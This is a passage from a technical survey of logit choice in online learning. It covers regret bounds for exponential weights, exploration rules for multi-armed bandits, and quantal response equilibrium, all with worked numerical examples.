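where W(t − 1) is the sum of exp(β Uⱼ(t − 1)) over all n actions. The proof finds a lower and an upper limit for the growth of W over the T rounds.

At the start all the totals are 0, so W(0) = n. At the end, W(T) is at least as large as the term for the best fixed action, whose total we can call U*. So

ln [W(T) / W(0)] ≥ βU* − ln n.

For the upper limit, note that round t multiplies action i's term by exp(β xᵢ(t)). The ratio W(t)/W(t − 1) is therefore the average of exp(β xᵢ(t)) over the actions, weighted by the learner's own probabilities. A result called Hoeffding's lemma covers such averages. For any random quantity X between 0 and 1, with E denoting the average,

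ln E[exp(βX)] ≤ β E[X] + β²/8.

To see why, treat the left side as a function of β. It equals 0 at β = 0, where its slope is E[X], and its second derivative is the variance of X under reweighted probabilities. Because X lies between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4, and integrating 1/4 twice gives β²/8.

In this case E[X] is the learner's expected payoff in round t. If G is the sum of these expected payoffs, adding up the T rounds gives

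ln [W(T) / W(0)] ≤ βG + β²T/8.

Combining the two limits and dividing by β gives the bound on regret:

U* − G ≤ (ln n)/β + βT/8.

The term (ln n)/β is large when β is small, because the learner is slow to favour the better actions. Raising β increases the term βT/8, because the learner follows short-lived leads that an opponent can reverse. The sum is smallest at β = √(8 ln n / T), where the two terms are equal and the bound is √((T/2) ln n).

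For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best β is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. This β multiplies total payoffs; if it multiplied the payoffs of a single round, choice would be almost uniform. An action whose payoff averages 0.1 less than the leader's trails by 100 after 1,000 rounds, and the learner then takes it only about 1/73 as often as the leader. With 1,000 actions instead of 10, the bound on regret rises only to 186.

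If payoffs range from 0 to L, the second term becomes βTL²/8, as in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025). The best β is L times smaller, just as it would be 100 times smaller if a player counted payoffs in pence instead of pounds.

G is an average over the learner's random draws, so the learner's actual total can differ from it. Over 10,000 rounds, the actual total has at most a 5% chance of falling more than 123 below G. Per round, this margin, like the regret, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

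No other rule can offer a much better guarantee. Roughgarden considers an opponent who sets every payoff by a coin toss, so every rule earns the same on average. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest action finishes about 77 ahead of that average. The lowest regret any rule can guarantee is therefore between 77 and 107.

The guarantee is for the worst case, and a learner who tunes β for that case can do worse in easier ones. Suppose that one of the 10 actions has a payoff of 1 in every round. Another of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bounds then limits the total loss of a learner with β = 1 to 3.6, however long it plays. With β = 0.043, the value tuned for the worst case, the limit is 55.

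The proof relies on full feedback because the totals include payoffs from actions the learner did not take. Under bandit feedback the learner has to estimate those payoffs, which the next section covers.

### Totals and averages

Economists usually apply logit to average payoffs, while computer scientists usually apply it to total payoffs. The total after t rounds is t times the average, so a precision of β on averages is about the same as a precision of β/t on totals. A learner who applies a fixed β to averages therefore behaves very differently in the long run from one who applies the same β to totals.

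Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, gives a bound that covers both. If the precision on totals in round t is β(t), and it never rises, the regret is at most

(ln n)/β(T) + [β(1) + … + β(T)]/8.

| Precision on totals in round t | Same rule's precision on averages | Limit on long-run average regret |
|---|---|---|
| β | βt | β/8 |
| √(4 ln n / t) | √(4t ln n) | 0 |
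| β/t | β | (ln n)/β |

A fixed β on totals works only if the learner knows T and tunes β to it. Otherwise the learner never stops reacting to small leads. Suppose a logit learner with β = 1 on totals and the same initial beliefs as before faces the alternating opponent again. One side's lead over the other never exceeds 2/3 and always favours the wrong side. Faure and Benaïm calculate that the learner wins about 42% of odd rounds and 34% of even ones in the long run. Its average regret is 0.122, just under the limit of 0.125 in the table.

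Applying a fixed β to average payoffs avoids this problem, because the average lead shrinks towards zero and the learner's choices approach a fair coin toss. However, the learner has a small permanent loss. In the earlier example with payoffs of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the learner with β = 5 still gives up 0.058 a round after a million rounds. The loss can't exceed (ln n)/β, the largest possible value of the entropy term, so cautious fictitious play does "nearly" as well as the best fixed action.

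Raising β reduces the permanent loss, but the learner approaches it more slowly. With 10 actions, β has to be 230 to reduce the permanent loss to 0.01 a round. After 10,000 rounds, Chernov's bound on that learner's loss is still 0.038 a round, more than three times the bound for a learner who applies a well-chosen β to total payoffs.

The middle row of the table combines the advantages of the other two. The learner becomes more precise about averages as evidence builds up, but its precision grows more slowly than the evidence. Its regret is at most √(T ln n), or 152 in the earlier example, and it doesn't need to know T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for a similar schedule was 215. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) derives the same bound as Chernov and shows that it is tight for two actions.

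Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi had asked Faure and Benaïm whether fictitious play is universally consistent if its smoothing gradually vanishes. They proved that it is, provided that the precision on averages goes to infinity no faster than t^ν for some ν below 1. The idea is easiest to see in continuous time, with s = ln t as the clock. Let B be the highest value of expected payoff plus entropy/β that the learner could get against the opponent's average past play, and let m be the learner's average payoff so far. The regret is at most B − m. Now suppose that the opponent plays some action. The average m moves towards what the learner's current mix earns against that action. B changes by what the same mix earns against that action, minus what it earns against average past play. Subtract one change from the other, and the payoff against the opponent's current action cancels, leaving

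d(B − m)/ds = −(B − m) + (entropy of the learner's mix)/β.

The opponent's choice has dropped out, so the gap shrinks to (ln n)/β or less whatever the opponent does. If β also grows without limit, the gap goes to zero. Real play happens in separate rounds with random draws, which disturb the gap, and a larger β magnifies the disturbances. The condition on ν keeps β growing slowly enough for averaging to smooth them out. The proof breaks down at ν = 1, and the learner who lost 0.122 a round is an example of that case.

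### What a consistent learner can still miss

Regret compares the learner's payoff with what another action would have earned against the moves the opponents actually made, so it ignores how they would have responded to that action. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more in the current round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's last move, always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while always cooperating would earn 3 every round. Yet the learner who always defects has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move the opponent made. For this reason, Fudenberg and Levine find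 the no-regret standard most natural when players meet anonymous opponents at random.

Consistency also allows the learner to overlook simple patterns. Against an opponent who alternates heads and tails, it requires the learner to win only half the time, though anyone who noticed the pattern would win every time. Fudenberg and Levine's remedy is conditional consistency, in which the learner sorts the rounds into categories, using only what it knows before seeing the outcome, and runs a separate smooth fictitious play in each. If it sorts them by the opponent's previous move, the opponent always plays tails in one category and heads in the other, so the learner soon wins nearly always. The learner earns almost as much as if it had known the frequencies in each category beforehand. The number of categories has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because if every round had its own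 category, the learner would have to match the best sequence of actions, which is impossible.

Consistency also need not lead players to a Nash equilibrium. Two players who both use logit fictitious play can cycle indefinitely, as a later section describes. If all players include their own intended action in their categories, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing only its own action, has a reason to change it. A correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

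Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Roughgarden gives a short proof. Suppose that each player's average regret is at most ε/2, and that Alice's average payoff is v, so Bob's is −v. Alice's low regret means that none of her actions would earn more than v + ε/2 against Bob's average mix. Bob's low regret means that none of his actions would keep Alice's payoff below v − ε/2 against her average mix. If both play their average mixes, neither can therefore gain more than ε by changing. With 10 actions each, payoffs that span a range of 1, and 10,000 rounds of exponential weights, ε is about 0.021. The result applies to averages over all rounds, and the players' choices may keep changing from one round to the next.

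Logit shares these guarantees with many other rules. Fudenberg and Levine's proof works for any smooth, strictly concave function in place of entropy, provided its slope becomes infinite as the probability of any action goes to zero. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's multilinear forecaster multiplies an action's weight each round by 1 + βxᵢ(t) instead of exp(βxᵢ(t)), and its regret bound has a similar form. Leonardos and Piliouras bound the regret of smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time relative of logit. A learner therefore has good reason to randomise smoothly, but the exponential formula is mainly convenient because it makes the proofs short and the bounds small.

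All of these rules except the last give old and new rounds equal weight, whereas people tend to react more to recent events. *Learning with Recency Bias* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2013) studies a learner whose belief after each round is a weighted average, with weight µ on the opponent's latest move and 1 − µ on the previous belief. With smooth choice, the learner does about as well as if it had known the weighted frequencies in advance. The long-run loss is at most a constant times 1/β + Cµβ, where β measures how sharply the learner responds to payoffs and C depends on the smoothing function. A learner who responds sharply therefore needs a long memory (a small µ), or a single move by the opponent will swing its choices too far.

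Fudenberg and Levine also built a rule for players who remember only a limited number of past moves. A player normally chooses smoothly, but if all the moves it remembers are the same and smooth choice already favours one action almost completely, it takes that action for certain. The rule is ε-consistent for each player. Suppose everyone uses it in a game with a sufficiently strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one where any player who deviates loses at least some minimum amount. Play then settles at a strict equilibrium with probability one. Fudenberg and Levine left open whether a similar rule exists for games whose only equilibria are mixed.

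## Is logit choice a good way to experiment when only the chosen action's payoff is seen?

Under bandit feedback, a learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. The guarantee for exponential weights in the previous section uses every action's payoff in every round, so it doesn't apply directly. Learners that experiment with logit choice usually apply it to each action's average payoff so far. With only a few actions, this works badly unless the learner already knows roughly how far apart the actions' payoffs are. It works much better if the noise on each action shrinks as the learner tries that action more often, and the plain rule can also do well when many actions are good.

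### How low the regret can go

Learning theorists study this problem as the stochastic multi-armed bandit. Each of n actions has its own fixed distribution of payoffs, and the learner gets an independent draw from the distribution of the action it takes. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the average payoff of the best action and that of action i, and Nᵢ for the number of times the learner takes action i in T rounds. The learner's pseudo-regret is

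Δ₁ E[N₁] + … + Δₙ E[Nₙ].

Pseudo-regret excludes luck in the payoffs. Ordinary regret compares the learner with whichever action happened to do best, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that random fluctuations alone make it of order √T. These fluctuations would hide a good learner's pseudo-regret, which grows only like ln T.

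Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no generally reliable learner can beat ln T. Suppose that every action is a coin that pays 1 with probability μᵢ and 0 otherwise, and that the best coin has probability μ*. In the long run, pseudo-regret divided by ln T is at least the sum, over the worse coins, of

Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl measures how quickly tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p show that this probability isn't q. For coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.0204, so over a million rounds the learner has to toss the worse coin about 680 times and loses about 68 in expected payoff.

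The reason is that if the 0.5 coin really paid slightly more than 0.6, the learner could still get the same results from N tosses of it, but with a probability smaller by a factor of about exp(−0.0204 N). If the learner stops at half the required number of tosses, this factor is 1/√T. In that case it would neglect the best coin for nearly all T rounds with a probability of about 1/√T, and so make about √T mistakes on average. Lai and Robbins ruled out such learners by considering only those whose number of mistakes grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. Without that condition, a learner who always tosses the same coin would have no regret whenever that coin was the best.

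### Raising the precision too slowly or too quickly

With two actions and correct estimates, a logit learner takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). If β stays at 5 and Δ is 0.1, this probability is 0.38 in every round, however long the learner plays. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, which is called linear regret. To avoid this, the learner has to raise β over time, which computer scientists call cooling.

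Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out how fast β has to rise. For regret to grow only like ln T, the probability of the worse action has to fall like 1/t, so β has to rise about as fast as (ln t)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 that is 10 ln t, and a learner with perfect estimates then takes the worse action about 9 times in 10,000 rounds. If β rises half as fast, the probability falls only like 1/√t, and the learner takes the worse action about 190 times. In general, if β rises more slowly than (ln t)/Δ by a factor of 1 + α, regret grows at least like T to the power α/(1 + α).

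This calculation assumes that the learner knows the payoffs. When it has to learn them, a rapidly rising β can lock in an early mistake. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this with an action that always pays 1/2 and a coin that pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ. With Δ = 0.1, this is the example from the first section, in which an exact maximiser could get stuck. Suppose β = 4 ln t and the learner tries each action once before using the logit rule.

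With probability 0.4 the coin pays 0, so its estimate is 0 while the sure action's is 1/2. The learner tosses the coin again in round t with probability

1/(1 + exp(4 ln t × 1/2)) = 1/(1 + t²).

That is 1/10 in round 3, 1/101 in round 10 and 1/10,001 in round 100. These probabilities shrink so fast that they sum to only 0.38 from round 3 on. Multiplying the chances of not tossing the coin in each of these rounds gives a probability of 0.68 that the learner never tosses it again. So the learner abandons the better action after one toss with a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.27, and from then on it loses 0.1 a round. Over a million rounds the expected loss is at least 27,000.

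The result holds for any β = c ln t with c above 2, because the probability of returning to the coin falls like t to the power −c/2, and these probabilities then have a finite sum. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore state it for any schedule that stays above 2 ln t from the start. The schedule β = 4 ln t can also rise too slowly. With Δ = 0.1, a learner who uses it and has learned both payoffs correctly still takes the sure 1/2 about 6,600 times in a million rounds, because a gap of 0.1 requires β = 10 ln t.

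No constant c solves both problems. If c is above 2, the learner can get stuck on the sure action. If c is 2 or less, regret grows like a power of T whenever the gap is smaller than 1/c. The paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that any monotone schedule, one in which β only rises or only falls, is suboptimal. The theorems don't quite support this, since the working schedule that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues offer never lowers β.

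In that schedule, β is 1 for the first 16en(ln T)/Δ² rounds, where e ≈ 2.718, and ln(tΔ²)/Δ afterwards. The learner's regret is then at most a constant times n(ln T)/Δ². With two actions, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner chooses almost at random for about 120,000 rounds, which adds about 5,700 to its regret. Then β jumps from 1 to 71. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the schedule artificial, because the learner has to know both T and Δ in advance, and a learner who knew Δ would already know much of what it was trying to find out.

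Epsilon-greedy choice has a similar weakness. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, it achieves logarithmic regret if ε falls like n/(d²t), where d is smaller than the smallest gap, but it performs much worse if d isn't close to that gap. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that plain logit choice is no better than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low. Researchers still study logarithmic cooling. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses a learner whose β is a constant times the logarithm of the number of rounds, in problems where actions also affect the situation the learner faces next.

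Another common way to use logit choice is policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. The learner keeps a score for each action and applies the logit formula to these scores instead of to average payoffs. After taking an action that had probability p and receiving a payoff of Y, it raises that action's score by sY(1 − p), where s is the step size, and lowers each other action's score by sY times that other action's probability.

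The step size has to suit the gap, just as the cooling schedule does. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time approximation of this method. With two actions, a step size slightly below Δ gives nearly the lowest possible regret. With more actions, the regret guarantee holds only for step sizes on the order of Δ²/ln T or less, and even at the largest of these the bound grows like (ln T)² instead of ln T. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the largest allowed step size is about 0.00004.

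The small step size is partly unavoidable. Lattimore constructed a problem with two nearly equal good actions and a number of bad ones that grows like ln T, in which any step size much above Δ² leads to linear regret. As the learner drops the bad actions, the scores of the two good ones rise, but chance pushes one ahead. By the time the bad actions are gone, the leader has nearly all the probability, and it is often the worse of the two. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved a similar guarantee for separate rounds and called the required step size "disappointing".

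### Noise that shrinks with each try

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues blame the failure of logit choice on its disregard for how often the learner has tried each action. They repair the rule by changing the Gumbel shocks from which economists derive it. In plain logit choice, the shocks to all the estimates have the same size, 1/β. In the repaired version, which they call Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, the learner takes the action with the highest value of

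(average payoff of action i) + (C/√Nᵢ) Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is a standard Gumbel draw, Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has tried action i so far, and C is a constant. The error in an average of N payoffs also shrinks like 1/√N, so the noise on each estimate stays in proportion to how wrong it might be. The learner needs no cooling schedule, because the noise falls as it gathers evidence.

Suppose that C = 1/2 and the coin has paid 0 on its only toss. If the learner has taken the sure action many times, the estimate for that action has hardly any noise on it. The learner then tosses the coin whenever the coin's shock, Z/2, is above 1/2, which has probability about 0.19 if the shocks average zero. That probability doesn't fall as the rounds go by, only when the learner tosses the coin again and gets another 0.

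For this rule, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order σ²(ln T)²/Δᵢ, summed over the worse actions. Here σ measures how widely payoffs vary and is at most 1/2 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't have to know T or Δ. If it underestimates σ, the bound is weaker but still holds. Because the logarithm is squared, the bound is worse than the best possible regret when T is large.

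Another of their bounds, which doesn't depend on the gaps, limits regret to 200σ√(nT) ln n. They also proved that the factor ln n can't be removed. The constant 200 makes the bound very loose. With 10 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 730,000, while the learner could lose at most a million.

Their simulations give a better idea of how well the rules perform. They used ten coins, nine paying with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.51, over a million rounds, and compared the repaired rule with logit choice under constant, logarithmic and square-root schedules. Some of the ordinary logit learners did reasonably well with a lucky choice of parameters. But when the first 5,000 payoffs of the best coin were set to 0, to imitate a very unlucky start, all the ordinary logit learners failed to find it. The repaired rule still did well, and slightly outperformed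 a rule based on upper confidence bounds.

*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) proposes a different fix, adding a small amount of pure exploration to logit choice. The amount can be arbitrarily small, but the regret bounds fail if it is zero.

### Other rules that count tries

The most widely studied alternative is the upper confidence bound rule from the first section. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, the learner takes the action with the highest value of

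(average payoff of action i) + √(α ln t / (2Nᵢ)),

where α is a constant above 2. With α = 3, a learner who got 0 from its first coin toss takes the sure action in rounds 3 and 4, then returns to the coin in round 5. If it kept neglecting an action, the term ln t would raise that action's bonus until the learner tried it again.

The regret of this rule is at most (2α/Δᵢ) ln T plus a constant, summed over the worse actions. For the coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, this upper bound is about 830 over a million rounds, while the lower bound is 68. Later proofs closed most of this gap. The learner never randomises, so an opponent who controls the payoffs can predict its choices and make it lose, as the previous section described.

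Thompson sampling does randomise. With coins, the learner draws at random from its current beliefs about each coin's probability, which start out uniform and change after each toss. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments, but the first proof that its regret is logarithmic came in 2012. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that its regret is essentially the same as that of the upper confidence bound rule.

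Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revived a rule from Odalric-Ambrym Maillard's 2013 PhD thesis that looks much more like logit choice. Write gᵢ for the difference between the highest average payoff and that of action i. An ordinary logit learner chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(−βgᵢ). Under Maillard's rule the probability is proportional to

exp(−Nᵢ gᵢ² / (2σ²)).

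The learner therefore has a separate precision for each action, and it rises with the number of tries.

The table compares these rules in round 100 of the coin example. The learner has tossed the coin once in one column and ten times in the other, and every toss has paid 0. In all other rounds it took the sure 1/2, and the Thompson learner is assumed to know this payoff.

| Rule | Chance of tossing the coin after one 0 | Chance after ten 0s |
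|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 4 ln t | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel, C = 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Upper confidence bound, α = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Maillard sampling, σ = 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.007 |

Only the logit learner ignores the difference between one toss and ten.

Bian and Jun could not verify the thesis's original proof, which Maillard confirmed was unclear, so they wrote a new one. They showed that the rule's regret approaches the lowest possible multiple of ln T, which is 5 ln T for a gap of 0.1 and σ = 1/2. They also proved that its regret on any problem is at most of order √(nT ln T). For a variant of the rule, the bound is of order √(nT ln n).

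Maillard's formula also has a practical advantage over Thompson sampling. A company can use its learner's recorded choices and payoffs to estimate what a different rule would have earned, but only if it knows the exact probability of each choice. Maillard's formula gives these probabilities directly, while Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration have no such formula. Bian and Jun recommend their rule as a replacement for logit choice.

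All these rules assume that each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. If an opponent can set the payoffs, the learner can go back to exponential weights and estimate the payoffs it did not see. The standard method is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". It uses losses, defined as 1 minus the payoff. After taking an action that had probability p, the learner adds the loss divided by p to that action's running total and leaves the other totals unchanged. For example, if an action has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, its total grows by 5 a tenth of the time, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. The learner then applies the logit formula to the totals, so that actions with smaller totals are more likely to be chosen.

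Unlike the learner who uses averages, the Exp3 learner can't permanently abandon an action. While it neglects an action, that action's estimated total loss stays the same and the favourite's keeps growing, until the neglected action becomes attractive again. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound pseudo-regret by √(2Tn ln n) if the learner knows T, whatever the opponent does. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 679, against 107 under full feedback. Seeing only one payoff a round therefore multiplies the bound by 2√n. Much of the difference is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(nT).

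### What a try is worth

These rules all make the learner try uncertain actions, but none calculates how much a try is worth. The Gittins index does this for a learner who has prior beliefs about every action and values each future round at a fixed fraction of the one before. The index of an action is the sure payoff per round that would make the learner indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the action with the option of switching to the sure payoff later. John Gittins proved that always taking the action with the highest index is optimal.

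Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate the idea with a search problem. A searcher can open boxes for a cost of 1 each and then keep one prize. One box is already open and contains 10. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the searcher could open only one more box, A would be better, since it adds 1 to the expected result and B adds 0.6. But the searcher can open the other box if the first is empty.

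The index of a box, g, is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For A, ½(14 − g) = 1, so g = 12. For B, ⅕(18 − g) = 1, so g = 13. The searcher should therefore open B first, which earns 11.4 on average instead of 11.3. Trying for the 18 first is worthwhile because the searcher can still open A if B doesn't contain it.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the optimal rule for choosing between a sure payoff and an uncertain one, such as the sure 1/2 and the coin. The learner experiments with the uncertain action if its index is above the sure payoff and avoids it if the index is below. A learner who avoids the coin learns nothing new about it and so never goes back to it.

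Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over the coin's probability and values each round half as much as the one before. The coin's expected payoff is 1/2 at first, so a toss sacrifices no expected payoff and might help. If the toss pays 0, the expected payoff falls to 1/3, and another toss sacrifices 1/6. Even if that toss revealed the coin's true probability, the expected later gains would be worth only about 0.04 today. The learner should therefore give up after one failure, although it would then abandon a coin that pays with probability 0.6 in 40% of cases.

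An exact maximiser gets stuck on the sure payoff in the same way, but for this impatient learner, settling for that payoff is the right decision. More patient learners should accept more failures before they give up. Low regret over a long horizon is therefore a sensible goal only for a learner who cares enough about the distant future.

The Gittins index is much harder to use than the other rules. It requires a prior, and even for coins the learner can only approximate the index, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", though the index often still works well in problems the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem assumes that an action stays the same while the learner isn't taking it. This is often untrue in a game, because the other players are learning too.

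Some learners want logit probabilities for their own sake, for instance to offer customers a varied selection. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, measure such a learner by how closely its choices match the logit probabilities for the true payoffs. They find that it needs hardly any directed exploration. After a short warm-up, it can apply the logit formula to its current estimates, because at a fixed β it has to keep taking every action anyway. The result doesn't extend to the limit of infinite β, where the goal becomes finding the best action and exploration matters again.

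### When good actions are plentiful

The stuck learner in the coin example does badly because the only alternative to the best action is a worse one. Overman and Bayati (2026) showed in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* that plain logit choice with a rising β can do well if there are many actions and a reasonable share of them are nearly perfect. They considered m coins whose probabilities come from a prior, such as the uniform, in which the chance of being within ε of 1 is roughly proportional to ε. The learner tosses each coin once and then applies the logit formula to the coins' average payoffs, with β rising in proportion to ln t.

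They proved that its Bayes regret, the average regret over problems drawn from the prior, is of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors. With about √T coins, this is of order √T, which is close to the lowest possible. The term m comes from trying every coin once. The term T/m arises because the best of m coins typically falls short of 1 by about 1/m, and the learner settles for coins that fall short by a little more than that.

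The proof depends on coins whose running averages always stay high. For a small number δ, about mδ of the coins have a probability within δ of 1, and each of these has at least a 20% chance that its running average never drops below 1 − 2δ. If r coins stay at or above that level, the logit learner chooses any particular coin whose average is below 1 − 3δ with probability at most exp(−βδ)/r in each round. Setting β to (2/δ) ln t in round t makes this bound 1/(rt²), so the total number of such choices stays small however long the learner plays. The learner's other random choices go to coins that are nearly as good as the best one.

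The schedule raises β very quickly. In the simulations with 100 coins and 10,000 rounds, β ≈ 22 ln t, more than ten times the level at which the learner can get stuck in the two-action problem. The simulated learner also gets stuck, but usually on a good coin.

In simulations with a uniform prior, 20 coins and 50,000 rounds, logit choice had an average regret of 604, compared with 1,056 for a learner who always took the coin with the highest average and 102 for Thompson sampling. Taking account of how often each coin had been tried therefore still helped with 20 coins. With 100 coins, logit choice did about as well as Thompson sampling. In shorter runs of 5,000 rounds with 400 coins, it had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 398 against 444. The upper confidence bound rule had about ten times as much regret as the others, because its bonus makes the learner keep returning to every coin.

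With many coins, most of the remaining regret comes from tossing each one once. Overman and Bayati removed the need for these tosses by giving the learner a prior estimate for each coin. With 2,000 coins and 50,000 rounds, accurate estimates reduced the logit learner's average regret from about 2,000 to 77. With quite inaccurate estimates, its average regret was 174, compared with 1,166 for Thompson sampling using the same estimates.

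Overman and Bayati draw an analogy with training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. They suggest this training may work without directed exploration because the model already gives correct answers reasonably often. They say the analogy is not a formal result.

The result depends on how common good actions are. When Overman and Bayati made nearly perfect coins rarer, the regret of the learner who always chose the coin with the highest average rose from 43 to 389 with 50 coins, and from 266 to 613 with 400. Their guarantee is also an average over the prior, so it doesn't protect a learner who faces a problem with few good actions.

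## What is an equilibrium when every player chooses with noise?

When everyone in a game chooses with noise, each player's noise changes the payoffs that the others respond to. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined an equilibrium for such players in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. A profile, which lists every player's choice probabilities, determines the average payoff of each action. The profile is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) if each player's noisy response to those payoffs gives back the same probabilities. Economists call it a logit equilibrium if the players respond by the logit formula.

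Write uᵢ(π) for the average payoff of a player's action i when the others play as in the profile π. In a logit equilibrium, every action of every player satisfies

πᵢ = exp(β uᵢ(π)) / [exp(β u₁(π)) + … + exp(β uₙ(π))].

Players now respond to the true average payoffs instead of the estimates used in earlier sections, as if they had finished learning, but their choices are still noisy.

The probabilities on the left also determine the payoffs on the right, so an equilibrium is a fixed point, a profile that the formula maps to itself. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has a logit equilibrium at every β. The set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex, and the logit response changes continuously with the profile. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point.

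### Matching pennies with a large prize

Suppose Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match (Up with Left, or Down with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. If Row plays Up with probability q and Column plays Left with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 9p from Up and 1 − p from Down. Column's is 1 − q from Left and q from Right.

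In the Nash equilibrium both players are indifferent between their two actions. Row is indifferent when 9p = 1 − p, so Column plays Left one time in ten. Column is indifferent when q = 1/2, so Row plays Up half the time. The size of Row's prize therefore affects only Column's mix. Row would still play Up half the time if the prize were 1 or 900 instead of 9.

In the logit equilibrium, q and p have to satisfy two equations together:

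q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(10p − 1))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(2q − 1))).

| β | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The numbers for β = 1 can be found by letting the players respond to each other in turn, starting with Column choosing at random. Up then pays 4.5 and Down 0.5, so Row plays Up 98% of the time. Column responds by playing Left only 28% of the time. That reduces Up's advantage to about 1.8, and Row lowers its share of Up to 85%. Repeating these steps brings the probabilities of Up and Left to 0.89 and 0.31. At β = 10 the same process never settles, although the equilibrium still exists. Later sections cover when play converges to an equilibrium.

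Row's own payoff matters because Column is noisy too. To make Row indifferent, Column would have to choose Right nine times as often as Left, and a logit player does that only if Right pays more by (ln 9)/β. At β = 1 this is 2.2, but the gap between Column's payoffs can't exceed 1. Even if Row always played Up, Column would still play Left 27% of the time, well above the 10% that makes Row indifferent, so Up pays more than Down and Row favours it. At β = 10 a gap of 0.22 is enough, which arises when Row plays Up 61% of the time. For large β, Row's probability of Up exceeds one half by about 1.1/β.

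As β rises, Row's probability of Up climbs from one half under uniform play to just under 0.90 when β is a little above 1, then falls back to one half at the Nash equilibrium. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, a documentation page for a program that computes equilibria, shows the same rise and fall in a game from Jack Ochs's experiments, where Row's two prizes are in a ratio of four to one. In that game, Row plays Up with probability 0.587 at β = 1, 0.618 at β = 2, 0.617 at β = 3, and one half in the limit.

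### Following the path

At β = 0 every player chooses uniformly, so there is only one logit equilibrium. As β rises, the equilibria form a curve starting from that point. Following McKelvey and Palfrey, Bland and Turocy (2024) call this curve the principal branch in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. The curve itself doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs.

If a sequence of logit equilibria converges to some profile as β goes to infinity, that profile is a Nash equilibrium. When one action's expected payoff in the limiting profile is lower than another's by Δ, the ratio of the worse action's probability to the better one's is about exp(−βΔ), which goes to zero. Only best responses therefore have positive probability in the limit.

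Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit equilibria. Suppose two players each get a payoff of 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But a noisy opponent sometimes chooses A, so A has a higher expected payoff than B, and a logit player chooses A more than half the time at every positive β.

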